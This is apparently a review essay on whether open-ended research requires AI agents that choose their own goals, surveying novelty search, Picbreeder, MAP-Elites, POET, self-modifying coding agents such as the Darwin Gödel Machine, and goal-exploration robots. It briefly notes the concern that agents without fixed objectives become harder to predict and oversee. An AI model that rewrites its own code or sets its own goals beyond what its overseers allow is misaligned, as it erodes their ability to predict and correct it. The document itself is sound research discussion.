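# Does open-ended research require an agent that sets its own goals?

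## What it means for a researcher to set its own goals

Open-ended research is research with no fixed endpoint. A project to sequence one virus ends when the laboratory has the sequence, but chemistry and number theory never end because answers keep leading to new problems. Someone has to decide which of those problems to take up. Scientists often decide for themselves, though funders, employers and supervisors also decide for them. AI systems can now carry a study from an idea to a written paper, so the same issue arises for machines. Can a person choose a machine's goals without making the research worse, or does open-ended research succeed only if the researcher, human or machine, chooses its own goals?

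The answer affects what kind of AI developers have reason to build. If good research requires self-chosen goals, a developer that wants AI to make discoveries is under pressure to build systems that set their own, and one that declines may fall behind. If people can choose the goals without making the research worse, a restricted system (one whose field and research question people set) can do the same job, and that pressure goes away. The answer also matters for safety. Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2025) point out in *Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents* that a fixed reward gives people some basis for predicting a learning system, since behaviour that earns a high reward is more likely than behaviour that earns a low one. Without a stable objective, people lose that basis, and rules that suited the system early on may stop working as it changes.

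King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, finds that current systems usually work in domains that people chose and rarely decide for themselves which scientific problems are important.

### Five levels of goal

"Setting a goal" can mean making any of several choices, and much of the disagreement comes from treating them as the same. The table separates five levels, using an invented example in which a research group wants a better electrolyte, the liquid that carries ions between a battery's two electrodes.

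| Level | What it fixes | In the invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | The field or broad area of the research | Materials for storing electricity |
| Question | The particular problem the project sets out to answer | Which electrolyte would let a lithium-metal battery charge safely at −20 °C? |
| Direction | The line of attack, or hypothesis, on that question | Solvents that hold lithium ions weakly will release them faster in the cold |
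| Objective | The measurable score for judging results during the work | Share of the original capacity left after 200 charging cycles at −20 °C |
| Subgoal | An intermediate step toward a goal already given | Make three candidate solvents and measure how well each conducts ions |

A person or a machine could make the choice at any of these levels. A ministry or company board might set the scope, or a machine might survey many fields and pick energy storage over carbon capture. A senior chemist could pose the question about cold charging, or a machine could arrive at it by reading reports of batteries that failed in winter. The chemist might require weakly binding solvents or leave the direction open, in which case the machine might try changing the salt instead. The group could set the objective by supplying a test rig that reports capacity after 200 cycles. Such a rig is an evaluator, a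 program or test that scores a result automatically. But the machine might also judge 200 cycles too slow and score candidates with a 20-cycle test it designed itself. Whoever does the work usually sets the subgoals. The chemist can also steer the work between rounds by looking at the latest batch and sending the machine to a different family of solvents.

An agent may be free to make choices at one level of research but not at another. It may choose every direction to explore on a question that people have set. It may also choose any question in battery chemistry as long as the answer raises capacity, in which case people set the objective but not the question. *The Agentic Researcher* (2026), a practical guide to working with AI in mathematics and machine learning, describes a common division of work. The researcher provides an idea or a well-posed question, along with metrics, constraints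 and some promising directions, and the agent then plans and runs experiments for hours or days. The guide ranks this as its highest degree of autonomy, although the researcher has set the scope, the question and the objective before the agent starts.

The levels also depend on the project. Measuring the conductivity of three solvents is a subgoal for the group in the example, but it could be the whole question of a student's thesis. This makes some descriptions of autonomy hard to interpret. For example, King defines "research-programme autonomy" as a level at which a system formulates subsidiary questions within a broad domain that people set. Whether those count as questions or subgoals depends on how broad the domain is.

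Single scales of autonomy hide these distinctions. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) rates The AI Scientist, a 2024 system that generates machine-learning papers, at L4 because the system's results feed into its next round of work. *AutoResearch AI* (2026) rates it at L2, the level for systems that carry out much of the research while people keep the authority to verify and accept it. The two surveys rate different things, and neither rating shows who picked the topic.

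*Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (Fujimura, 2026) separates three decisions: setting the research area, choosing a specific question, and selecting which outputs to report. A user of The AI Scientist names a subfield of machine learning, and the system generates ideas within it. The AI co-scientist proposes and ranks hypotheses in response to research goals that scientists give it. Jr. AI Scientist starts from a paper that a person supplies. The decision about what to report is easy to overlook. The AI Scientist-v2 team picked the most promising complete output to submit to a workshop, and a reader who sees only the best of several papers may credit the system with judgement that people exercised afterwards.

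*Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026) uses a similar breakdown for laboratory work, replacing the single scale with four questions: who chooses the scientific objective, who chooses the next experiment, who handles the physical work and its failures, and who decides whether the evidence supports the claim. One instrument may choose its own measurement points under a mission objective set by people, while another automates both transport and selection but needs an expert to identify the product. *ZGCM-1* (2026), a report on developing a language model, keeps a scale but distinguishes "full" from "high" autonomy by whether the AI forms research objectives. It rates AI separately on each task, placing it at the "high" level for running experiments and two levels lower for designing model architectures and learning algorithms.

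None of this measures how good the research is. King notes that a system working on a question chosen by people may make an important discovery, while one that picks its own problems may produce trivial or incorrect work. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) treats autonomy as a design decision that developers can change without changing the underlying model. This complicates comparisons between free and restricted systems, because if the freer system also runs on a stronger model, that model may fully explain its better results.

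It can also be unclear when a goal is a researcher's own. In *Deterministic Autonomous Systems*, Covrigaru and Lindsay (1991) argued that an autonomous system needs the right kinds of goals and the ability to select among existing ones, but need not create new ones. By their standard, a machine that picks cold charging from a list of ten problems is choosing its goal even if its maker wrote the list. A stricter standard would also depend on where the list came from, but human scientists might not meet it either. *Who Decides a Scientist's Research Agenda*, a study of German professors, treats their choice of topic as a matter of degree, shaped by both individual choice and outside constraints.

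A high-level choice can determine much about the more specific choices that follow. While Fujimura was developing a research agent, the instructions for nine of the 13 trial runs named computer science as the field, and in the last two of those nine the agent chose to study document retrieval and caches. A later version of the instructions named no field and suggested societal problems that open data could help with. The same model then wrote 15 candidate questions, 14 of them about societal problems, and chose to study the monitoring of chemical pollutants in drinking water. Other parts of the instructions also changed, so this was not a controlled experiment. Still, although the agent formally chose its own question in both cases, a sentence or two from a person appears to have determined what kind of question it was.

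### What "open-ended" means

The meaning of "open-ended" is also unsettled. In *A Definition of Open-Ended Learning for Goal-Conditioned Agents*, Sigaud, Baldassarre and colleagues (2023) counted more than 200 machine-learning papers that used the term "open-ended learning" in 2022. They found that very few tried to define it, and that there was no consensus on how it differs from related ideas such as lifelong learning.

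A precise definition came a year later from Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*. In plain words, a process is open-ended if it keeps producing things that are new to an observer and that the observer can learn from. Formally, a system S produces a sequence of artifacts X₁, X₂, X₃ and so on, which might be papers, designs or strategies. An observer O who has seen the first t artifacts predicts a later one, number T. The loss ℓ(t, T) measures how wrong that prediction is, and E denotes an average over any randomness in the artifacts. The sequence is novel if

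for every t and every T > t, there is a T′ > T such that E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)].

Freeze the observer's knowledge at any moment, and something harder to predict always lies further ahead. The sequence is learnable if

for every T and every t < t′ < T, E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)].

Here the artifact is fixed, and the observer predicts it better after seeing more of the history. A system is open-ended for that observer if and only if both conditions hold.

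Novelty and learnability each rule out cases that the other would allow. A television showing random static is learnable for a while, but once the observer knows the statistics of the static, nothing new remains. If someone keeps switching it to unrelated random channels, every switch brings novelty, but past channels don't help the observer predict the next one, so it is not learnable. Hughes and colleagues give a research laboratory as an example that can meet both conditions. The artifacts are its papers, and the observer is a student at another laboratory, who finds later papers increasingly surprising but easier to follow after reading the earlier ones. The observer's choice of loss determines what counts as interesting, because it sets which features of a paper are worth predicting.

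These formulas have no term for a goal or for whoever chose it. If two laboratories publish the same papers in the same order, an outside student must judge them equally open-ended, even if the director assigns every question in one and the staff choose the questions in the other. Hughes and colleagues accept a similar case. They count AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players at the board game Go, as open-ended for human experts because training kept producing strategies that surprised the experts and that they could learn from. Yet people had invented the game and its rule for winning. So the definition does not require an open-ended researcher to set its own goals.

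The definition also doesn't show that self-set goals are unnecessary. Hughes and colleagues regard AlphaGo as too narrow to discover new science by self-play alone. They also discuss AdA, an agent that trained on tasks from a simulated world with 25 billion task variants. Its novelty began to level off after about a month, which they attribute to limits in the range of tasks and the size of the agent's neural network. Perhaps any supply of problems that people fix in advance eventually runs out, but that is an empirical claim that needs evidence.

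Sheth and colleagues adopt the same two conditions, but they also describe open-ended AI as adapting "without being given an explicit goal". This makes self-direction, or at least the absence of an assigned goal, part of what "open-ended" means, which settles the question by definition. Sigaud and colleagues treat self-direction and open-endedness as separate properties. They let an open-ended learner's goals come from its environment, from the agent itself, or from the agent under the influence of others. They add that generating its own goals does not make an agent open-ended, because it may keep drawing from the same small set.

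A newer definition makes the separation sharper. Zhu and Van Roy (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Definition for Open-Ended Learning*, object that an agent could produce novel and learnable behaviour forever without getting better at anything. They start from a reward and ask how much an agent must know to earn it. The "bit-equivalent" of a reward level ρ is the smallest amount of information about the environment that an agent needs, on average, to choose an action with expected reward of at least ρ:

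B(ρ) = inf I(θ; A), over all choices of action A with expected reward ≥ ρ,

where θ stands for the unknown facts about the environment and I for mutual information, the amount that the choice of action reflects about those facts. An environment is open-ended if some agent can keep its average bit-equivalent growing in proportion to time.

Zhu and Van Roy prove that there is an environment where an agent can keep learning forever under a fixed reward rule that it played no part in setting. The environment has an endless row of switches, each of which adds a hidden amount to the reward or takes some away. The amounts average minus one, so flipping switches blindly loses reward on average. At each step the agent turns on any finite number of switches and sees only a noisy total. There are always more helpful switches to find, so learning never has to stop. This is a counterexample, at least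 in a toy setting, to the idea that endless learning requires self-set objectives. Real research may be different, because here each switch counts separately, so a step that raises the reward is always a step in the right direction.

### Three claims and the main views

People who say that open-ended research needs self-set goals may mean any of three things. They may mean that such goals are necessary in principle, so that no amount of skill or computing power could replace them. They may mean that such goals improve results in practice. Or they may mean that systems without self-set goals will lose to competing systems that have them.

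One clear case of successful open-ended research on goals that someone else chose would refute the claim that self-set goals are necessary. Showing that they help would require comparing researchers of similar ability who differ in whether they choose their own goals. Whether a machine that picks its own questions would outcompete others also depends on speed, cost and what customers and governments will accept. Such a machine might win only because it never waits for a person to reply. If nobody trusts it enough to use it, it might lose even with better ideas. Each of these claims can also hold at one level and fail at another. For example, a machine may need to choose its own directions but not its scope.

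Kenneth Stanley and Joel Lehman argue that ambitious objectives tend to be deceptive, meaning that following the score leads the search away from the steps needed to reach them. They think searching for what is new and interesting can get further. Researchers who work on autotelic agents, which generate, select and pursue their own goals, argue that this ability lets an agent keep acquiring skills that no designer listed in advance. Others hold that people can set the question and the objective and leave the rest to machines. Some expect systems restricted in this way to fall behind competitors because human choice is slow, while others expect them to keep pace. Defenders of academic freedom similarly argue that human scientists should work on topics they choose themselves.

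## The case that fixed objectives block discovery

Kenneth Stanley and Joel Lehman developed their case against objectives in evolutionary computation, a branch of computer science that searches for solutions by imitating natural selection. An evolutionary algorithm starts with a population of candidates, such as robot controllers or images. It scores each one, makes randomly altered copies of those that score best, and repeats this for many generations. The score, or fitness, usually measures how close a candidate comes to what the programmer wants. In *Abandoning Objectives*, Lehman and Stanley (2011) argued that using such a score can keep the search from reaching the programmer's goal.

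A hard result depends on intermediate steps, which critics of fixed objectives call stepping stones. A score that measures closeness to the result rewards a stepping stone only if it already resembles the result or does part of its job. Otherwise, the search discards it and loses the route through it. Their example is the Chinese finger trap, a woven tube that grips harder when someone pulls their fingers apart. The person can escape only by pushing their fingers together, which seems to make things worse, so a search that rewarded only visible progress would reject that move.

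They expect the problem to be worse for more ambitious objectives, because people know less about the steps toward a distant goal and so can't write a score that rewards those steps. Woolley and Stanley (2011), in *On the Deleterious Effects of A Priori Objectives on Evolution and Representation*, point to natural evolution, which produced flight and human intelligence without aiming at either. Woolley (2012), in a dissertation that Stanley supervised, attributes the problem to the assumption that intermediate steps will look more and more like the final objective.

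To counter a misleading score, programmers could already lead the search through a series of easier tasks or protect unusual candidates from competition. Lehman and Stanley reply that designing the series requires knowing the stepping stones in advance, and that protecting unusual candidates still leaves the search guided by that score.

Of the five levels of goal, this argument concerns only the objective. It leaves open who should choose the field or the question.

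### Novelty search

An objective can be deceptive. Suppose a robot in a maze is scored on how close it is to the exit when time runs out. One dead end stops just short of the exit, while the true route first leads away from it. A robot that drives into the dead end scores much better than one that gets a third of the way along the true route, so the algorithm copies the robots in the dead end. Small changes to these robots only lower their score, so the population stays there.

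Novelty search, Lehman and Stanley's alternative, rewards a candidate for doing something new:

1. The programmer chooses a behaviour description, a list of numbers that records what a candidate did. In the maze it is the robot's final position.
2. The algorithm runs each candidate and compares its behaviour with those of the current population and of an archive, which stores behaviours that were unusual when they first appeared.
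3. The candidate's novelty is its mean distance to its k nearest neighbours among those behaviours:

   ρ(x) = (1/k) × [dist(x, μ₁) + dist(x, μ₂) + … + dist(x, μₖ)]

Here μ₁ is the behaviour nearest to candidate x's, μ₂ is the next nearest, and so on. If k is 3 and the three nearest robots stopped 2, 3 and 7 units away, the novelty is 4.
4. A behaviour enters the archive if its novelty exceeds a threshold.
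5. The most novel candidates become the parents of the next generation.

The program also checks whether any robot has reached the exit, but only to determine when to stop. Once several robots have finished in the dead end, finishing there scores low, so the search moves elsewhere, and the archive keeps it from drifting back.

Lehman and Stanley tested this with NEAT, an algorithm that starts with small neural networks and evolves larger ones. They kept the same settings and changed only the reward, which was novelty, closeness to the exit, or a random number. The table shows how many runs solved each maze.

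| Maze | Novelty | Closeness to exit | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 40 of 40 | 40 of 40 | 21 of 40 |
| Hard | 39 of 40 | 3 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Hard, with two outer walls removed | 5 of 100 | 2 of 100 | – |

Novelty search took 18,274 evaluations on average to solve the medium maze, while rewarding closeness to the exit took 56,334. In the hard maze, rewarding closeness worked no better than rewarding robots at random. Novelty search also produced two-legged robots that walked further than those evolved to walk far. But Lehman and Stanley drew the mazes with dead ends near the exit, so the results show that a sensible-looking score can be useless, but not how often this happens in research.

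### Picbreeder

Picbreeder, a website where visitors evolved pictures, is a less artificial case. Visitors chose the pictures they liked from a small set, and the software bred the next set from those. They could publish a result for others to continue from. One line of pictures led to a convincing skull in 74 generations, through images that looked like a crescent, a doughnut and a dish. Visitors picked those earlier images because the images themselves appealed to them.

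Woolley and Stanley made each of six published Picbreeder pictures a fixed target. They kept Picbreeder's software and its way of encoding images, but replaced the visitor with a score for how closely a candidate's pixels matched the target. Each target got 20 runs of up to 30,000 generations, with a population ten times the size of Picbreeder's. The search reached the simplest pattern in 14 of its 20 runs, the crescent in 11 and the eye in one. It never reached the warped pattern, the butterfly or the skull. The successful run for the eye took 4,840 generations to reach a picture that a visitor had originally found in 12. The networks that produced the crescent were also inefficient, averaging 26 connections where the original had seven.

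Woolley and Stanley argue that replacing the pixel-matching score with a more accurate one would make the results worse. The early ancestors of the eye look nothing like an eye, so a better measure of resemblance would penalise them more heavily.

A weakness of the comparison is that Picbreeder's visitors succeeded if they found any appealing picture, while the automated runs had to produce one particular picture. Woolley and Stanley acknowledge that the software found the skull once and has shown no tendency to find it again, but they reply that what matters is the steady supply of interesting pictures. That is a reasonable standard for research with no endpoint, but it doesn't help a group that needs an electrolyte for cold weather. The quality of the pictures also depended on human judgement, since a person selected them in every generation.

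### Where novelty alone fails

Lehman and Stanley themselves found a limit to novelty search, shown in the last row of the maze table. With two outer walls gone, a robot could always end up somewhere new by driving off in a slightly different direction, and it learned nothing about the maze. Novelty search does not require, as Hughes and colleagues do, that an observer be able to learn from what is new.

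Kistemaker and Whiteson (2011), in *Critical Factors in the Performance of Novelty Search*, measured how much novelty search's performance depends on the behaviour description. In one test, each candidate consisted of four points on a 100-by-100 grid, and the task was to move the first point to the far corner. When the description included only that point, novelty search needed 63,440 evaluations on average. When it also included the three irrelevant points, 29 of 70 runs had not succeeded after two million evaluations.

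A smaller description isn't always better, though. Kistemaker and Whiteson returned to the single relevant point and halved the number of distinct behaviours in two ways. When they treated mirror-image positions with equal prospects as identical, the average fell to 27,427 evaluations. When they treated positions near the target as identical to positions far from it, only six of 70 runs succeeded. They conclude that novelty search depends on prior knowledge of what affects fitness, and that finding a good description may be as hard as solving the problem.

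Extra detail does not always hurt. Lehman and Stanley recorded 200 positions along each robot's path in the hard maze and saw no significant loss. Kistemaker and Whiteson suggest this was because positions along a path through that maze are closely correlated, so the extra ones added few genuinely different behaviours. In a star-shaped maze, recording eight positions worked better than recording one, which their theory did not predict.

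Later researchers mostly responded by adding guidance. *Exploring Promising Stepping Stones by Combining Novelty Search with Interactive Evolution* (2012) acknowledges that novelty search gets lost in unrestricted domains, and combines it with human selection. *Systematic Derivation of Behaviour Characterisations in Evolutionary Robotics* (2014) adds a fitness score. *BR-NS* (2021) identifies a problem with the novelty formula. As behaviour descriptions gain dimensions, the nearest and furthest neighbours often become almost equally distant, so the distances no longer distinguish a new behaviour from a familiar one. Most published descriptions had avoided this by using fewer than eight dimensions.

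Research is more like the open maze than the walled one, because a chemist can mix new compounds indefinitely without learning anything about batteries. Someone has to decide which differences matter. In novelty search, the programmer does this by choosing how to describe behaviour instead of by setting an objective. *Agent Spaces* (2021) notes that the exploration therefore depends on the programmer's beliefs.

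### Keeping a score while preserving variety

Quality-diversity methods keep a fixed score but use it only to compare similar candidates. *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites* (Mouret and Clune, 2015) describes one called MAP-Elites. The user chooses a score, such as a robot's speed, and a few traits that can vary, such as its height and weight. The algorithm divides the possible heights and weights into a grid of cells and places some random designs in it. It then repeatedly picks an occupied cell at random, alters a copy of the design there, and measures the new design's speed, height and weight. The new design goes into the cell that matches its height and weight if that cell is empty or holds a slower robot.

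In MAP-Elites, a slow, heavy robot survives until a faster one of similar height and weight appears. An algorithm that selected only for speed would have discarded it. Altered copies of that robot may turn out light and fast and land in a distant cell, which researchers call goal switching. Mouret and Clune cite an experiment in which MAP-Elites found better solutions for the cells than separate searches aimed at each cell. They also report that it often found a better overall solution than algorithms that searched only for the best one, though they called their own experiments preliminary.

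Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2019), in *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)*, describe a similar result with pictures. A program called the Innovation Engine evolved images to fit many categories at once, with a neural network scoring the fit. Good images in one category often evolved from images in categories that seemed unrelated. Picbreeder's skull had a similar history, but people had fixed all of the Innovation Engine's targets in advance. Pursuing many fixed targets together supplied stepping stones that a single target would have excluded.

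### POET

Wang and colleagues, whose group also included Stanley, argued that varied solutions are not enough if the problem stays the same. In their view a truly open-ended process must also change the environment, and ultimately the reward. Their system, POET, invents obstacle courses for a simulated two-legged walker while it trains walkers to cross them. It starts with flat ground and one untrained walker, then repeats three operations:

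- It randomly alters courses whose walkers already do well. It keeps new courses that are neither too easy nor too hard for current walkers, giving priority to the most unusual.
- It trains each walker on its own course.
- It tries walkers on other courses, and moves one across if it beats the walker already there.

POET produced courses with wide gaps, high stumps and steep steps, along with walkers that could cross them. Wang and colleagues then trained new walkers directly on five of those courses, with the same training algorithm and five attempts per course. A walker needed 230 points to succeed. The best direct attempts scored between 13.6 and 39.6 because the walkers learned to stop before an obstacle, which avoided the penalty for falling.

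In a second comparison, the walker trained on a curriculum that began on flat ground and grew harder step by step toward the target course. This approach also consistently fell short, even with as much training as POET used on the successful line of courses.

These tests favour POET in two ways. Wang and colleagues chose the target courses after POET had solved them, which they describe as hard to avoid when a system has no target of its own. They also gave the curriculum only as much training as POET used along the successful line, leaving out POET's training on other branches. The curriculum could only make obstacles larger, so it could never take a detour. The experiment shows that a direct curriculum failed on courses that POET's branching search solved, but a person might have designed a better curriculum.

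POET comes closer than novelty search to choosing its own goals, because it generates its own tasks. People still set the kinds of obstacle, their maximum sizes, the reward for walking and the acceptable range of difficulty. *Enhanced POET* (2020) describes the original as a step toward unbounded invention that had not yet achieved it.

### The Darwin Gödel Machine

Newer systems use language models to propose changes, where earlier systems made them at random. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) traces this development from Evolution through Large Models, in which a model trained on code rewrote programs, to agents that rewrite themselves. AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind coding agent, also uses language models to propose new programs.

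*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu et al., 2025) applied the stepping-stone idea to an agent that edits its own code. The system starts with an archive containing one coding agent, which consists of a language model and the software around it. In each round, an agent from the archive modifies its own software but not the underlying model. The system tests the new version on programming tasks and adds it to the archive if it can still edit code.

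An agent's chance of becoming a parent is proportional to

w = s × 1/(1 + n),

where s rises with its test score and n is the number of working offspring it already has. An agent with three such offspring gets a quarter of the weight of an equally good agent with none. Weak agents keep a small chance too.

Zhang and colleagues removed parts of the system to see what each contributed. The table shows the share of tasks the best agent solved on SWE-bench, which consists of bugs in real software, and Polyglot, which covers several programming languages.

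| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full system | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| Always modifies the best agent so far | 39.7% | 30.0% |
| Always modifies the latest working agent | 23.0% | 14.0% |
| Original agent makes all the modifications | 39.0% | 28.0% |

Zhang and colleagues tested a version of their system "without open-ended exploration", which always modifies the latest agent, and it barely improved. But this version can't return to an earlier agent after a bad change, so it is a weak baseline. A version that always modifies the best agent is a fairer comparison, because it differs from the full system only in never building on agents that look worse. The full system scores about ten percentage points higher than that version on SWE-bench and about eight points higher on Polyglot.

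The history of the winning SWE-bench agent supports this reading. Two of its ancestors scored below their parents, and a search that always followed the best score would have abandoned that line.

The size of the benefit is uncertain. Zhang and colleagues report repeat runs only for the full system, and only on Polyglot. A SWE-bench run cost about $22,000 with the full system and about $10,000 without the archive, so the extra spending may explain some of the difference in performance. The experiments also used models from 2024 and early 2025, and a stronger model might propose fewer bad changes and so benefit less from an archive.

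Later systems change other parts of the design. Hyperagents can edit the procedure that governs their modifications, according to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent*. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which guides its search with a measure taken over an agent and all its descendants (its clade). In 2011, Kistemaker and Whiteson had similarly defined a candidate's potential as the likely fitness of its descendants, but they could not compute it for realistic problems. If a system can estimate this potential well, even a fixed objective can reward stepping stones.

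### Varied search or self-chosen goals?

All these systems outperformed a narrower search in at least some tests, but they left different choices to people.

| System | What people chose | What the system varied |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty search | Behaviour description and test for success | Which behaviours to build on |
| Picbreeder | The parents of every generation | Random changes to the pictures |
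| MAP-Elites | Score and dimensions of variation | Which designs to alter |
| POET | Kinds of obstacle, reward and range of difficulty | The courses to train on |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | Benchmark and archive rules | Changes to its own code |

The evidence supports varied search much more than it supports letting agents choose their own goals. MAP-Elites and the Darwin Gödel Machine escaped dead ends while working toward a score that people had fixed. Their advantage came from keeping candidates that would have been discarded if only the highest scorers survived. POET benefited from generating its own tasks, but these served as subgoals under a fixed reward for walking.

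Stanley and Lehman's argument also applies to objectives that an agent sets for itself, because the danger lies in how strictly the search follows the score, whoever chose it. An agent that decides to draw a skull, and then rewards only pictures that resemble one, will discard the same crescents and dishes it would discard if a person had set the goal. For this reason, Picbreeder visitors who arrived with a particular picture in mind often found the site frustrating. Conversely, a person can assign a machine a question and instruct it to keep results that don't yet look useful.

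Their argument is stronger where nobody can define a score. The experiments with mazes, walkers and coding agents all had a test for success, and MAP-Elites requires one. Much research has no such test, so someone has to judge which results are interesting enough to build on, as Picbreeder's visitors did. A fixed test can also become too easy. Under the Darwin Gödel Machine's rules, an agent that solves every task can no longer become a parent, so further progress would need harder tasks. Zhang and colleagues suggest letting the tasks evolve along with the agents, but people could also supply new ones.

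## The case for agents that generate their own goals

Novelty search gives an agent no goal, but Pierre-Yves Oudeyer, Cédric Colas and their colleagues at Inria, France's national computer-science institute, think an agent should have many goals and choose them itself. Their model is the young child, who decides to reach for a cup or knock over a tower, practises for a while and then moves on, without anyone having listed the skills to acquire. In *Autotelic Agents with Intrinsically Motivated Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, Colas, Karch and colleagues (2020) attribute to this "developmental" approach the strong claim that only autotelic agents, which set their own goals, can explore an open-ended environment and keep building a repertoire of skills there.

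One reason to let agents generate their own goals is that an agent whose engineers write all the rewards learns only what they thought to reward. Another is that a reward for a difficult skill may not help a beginner. Forestier, Mollard and Oudeyer (2017), in *Intrinsically Motivated Goal Exploration Processes with Automatic Curriculum Learning*, argue that infants would find it extremely hard to learn walking or tool use by pursuing only those skills, because the rewards are rare or deceptive. Infants learn these skills by pursuing easier goals that turn out to be stepping stones.

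### How goal exploration works

Forestier and colleagues call their method an intrinsically motivated goal exploration process. "Intrinsically motivated" means that the agent values a goal for what it learns by pursuing it, and not because someone assigned it. They give the example of a wheeled robot in a room with a ball. In simplified form, the robot would explore as follows:

1. **Represent a goal space.** The robot measures how far the ball moves in each trial, and in which direction. Every possible movement of the ball is a goal, and a formula scores how close a trial came to it.
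2. **Sample a goal**, such as moving the ball one metre to the right.
3. **Act.** The robot finds the earlier trial whose result came closest to the goal and repeats its movements with small random changes.
4. **Record the outcome**, whether or not the robot reached the goal.
5. **Reuse it.** The robot can score the same trial against any other goal. If it aimed right and the ball went left, it has learned a way to push the ball left.

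The robot then samples another goal. Because it chooses a result first and then works back to a movement, more of its trials affect the ball. Choosing random movements would be simpler, but most of them would never touch the ball. Many of the goals may be impossible, but trying to reach them still produces varied results.

Forestier, Portelas and colleagues (2022) point out in the revised version of the paper that MAP-Elites fits the same scheme. Each cell of its grid amounts to a goal, such as being as fast as possible at a given height and weight.

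### Choosing goals by learning progress

The agent still needs a rule for sampling goals. Oudeyer's group favours learning progress, which directs practice to the goals where the agent's ability is changing fastest. Gaven, Carta and colleagues (2025), in *MAGELLAN*, define it as

LP(g) = |C_now(g) − C_before(g)|,

where C(g) is the agent's estimated chance of achieving goal g. What the agent would like to know is how much it will improve with more practice, and past change stands in for that. The agent picks a goal at random with probability ε, and otherwise picks each goal in proportion to its learning progress. With n goals, the chance of picking g is

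p(g) = ε/n + (1 − ε) × LP(g) / (sum of LP over all goals).

Suppose an agent has three goals and ε is 0.2.

| Goal | Success before | Success now | Learning progress | Chance that the agent picks it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mastered | 95% | 97% | 0.02 | 12% |
| Learnable | 20% | 48% | 0.28 | 81% |
| Impossible | 0% | 0% | 0 | 7% |

The agent picks at random 20% of the time, which gives each of the three goals a 6.7% chance, and it divides the other 80% between two of them in the ratio 2 to 28. Once success on the learnable goal levels off, progress on it falls towards zero and the agent chooses it less often. If the agent starts to forget the mastered goal, it returns to practise it, because the formula uses the absolute value of progress.

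Simpler rules for choosing goals can fail. An agent that sought out its failures would spend its time on the impossible goal. One that looked for medium difficulty would do well in this example, but it could get stuck on predicting coin tosses, where it succeeds half the time and never improves. Choosing goals by learning progress also has a weakness, because an achievable goal that the agent has never reached looks the same as an impossible one. Picking some goals at random gives the agent a chance to discover that such a goal is achievable.

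### The robot with two joysticks

Forestier and colleagues tested goal exploration on a humanoid robot whose one working arm could reach two joysticks. The right joystick controlled a toy robot, which could push a ball, and the ball's movement switched on lights and sounds. Nobody told the humanoid robot that the joystick was a tool. There were also eight objects that it could not affect. Each method was tested in three runs of 5,000 five-second movements, except random movement, which had one run.

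| How the robot chose what to try | What it explored |
|---|---|
| Random movements | Many hand positions, little else |
| Goals for the ball only | No more than random movements |
| Goals for seven objects or effects in a fixed order, from hand to sound | Much in some runs, little in others |
| Random goals for any object | Far more, including light and sound |
| Goals for objects with high learning progress | About the same as with random goals |

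The robot that aimed only at the ball had the problem Lehman and Stanley describe. It had to work the joystick before it could move the ball, and nothing rewarded it for touching the joystick. With varied goals, one skill led to another. Random movements almost never reached the right joystick, but movements aimed at the left joystick hit the right one about 5% of the time. Movements aimed at the right joystick then moved the toy robot about 15% of the time.

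So an engineer who wants only the ball moved should still let the robot practise on other objects. But the robot's own judgement about goals made no apparent difference in this experiment, since drawing them at random worked about as well. Forestier and colleagues said they needed more runs to separate the two methods. In the 2022 version, which added a simulated arm and a Minecraft task, they report that random choice does surprisingly well, especially when the robot can affect every object. They also report that a curriculum designed by hand with expert knowledge explored about as efficiently as one based on learning progress, although the fixed order had seemed clearly worse in 2017.

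### A chemistry robot that sets itself targets

Grizou, Points and colleagues (2020) applied goal exploration to a scientific problem in *A curious formulation robot enables the discovery of a novel protocell behavior*. They studied oil droplets in water, which can move, divide and fuse, and serve as simple models of early cells. Their robot mixed four oils in chosen proportions, released droplets of the mixture into a dish and filmed them for 90 seconds.

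The chemists chose to measure the droplets' speed and how often they divided. Before each experiment, the program drew a random target, such as fast droplets that divide often. It then used all earlier results to predict which mixture would come closest, and the robot tested that mixture. For comparison, the robot also tried mixtures at random. Each method was run three times at each of two temperatures, with 1,000 experiments per run.

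| Result, averaged over three runs | Self-set targets | Random mixtures |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the observable behaviours seen at 27 °C | 73.4% | 22.5% |
| Experiments with droplets faster than 3 mm/s at 27 °C | 395 | 28.7 |
| Experiments with droplets faster than 3 mm/s at 22.6 °C | 93 | 19.3 |

At 27 °C, self-set targets produced more variety in 128 experiments than random mixtures did in 1,000. The difference at the lower temperature was not statistically significant. The measure of variety also favours goal exploration, because it is the share of the range of speeds and divisions that the robot covered, and the program drew its targets from that same range. This objection applies less to the count of fast droplets, since nobody had asked for speed in particular. But random mixing is a weak baseline, and a chemist choosing each mixture might have done much better.

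The robot's work led to the unexpected finding that room temperature affects how many droplets move fast. In an earlier set of runs, the third repeat had produced no droplets faster than 5 mm/s, although the first two had. The chemists checked the chemicals, the robot and the tracking software for a cause, and came to suspect the room temperature, which nobody had recorded. The controlled runs in the table confirmed that temperature mattered. A change of 4.4 °C made a large difference to the number of fast droplets when the robot set its own targets, but the difference was too small to distinguish from chance when it used random mixtures. The chemists then ran targeted experiments and identified six stages of droplet motion.

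The program chose its own subgoals at random, and these made the temperature effect visible. But the chemists noticed the anomaly, asked why the droplets' behaviour had changed and designed the experiments that explained it. They had also chosen the scope of the research and its first question, which was what these droplets can do.

### Searching artificial worlds

Researchers have also used goal exploration on Lenia, a continuous version of the Game of Life in which simple local rules can produce lifelike moving patterns. In *Discovering Sensorimotor Agency in Cellular Automata using Diversity Search*, a 2024 study, the designers defined each goal as a position on the grid. The program searched for rules and starting patterns that would produce a compact pattern able to reach that position despite obstacles. The designers also rewarded compactness, because patterns in Lenia very often explode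 or collapse.

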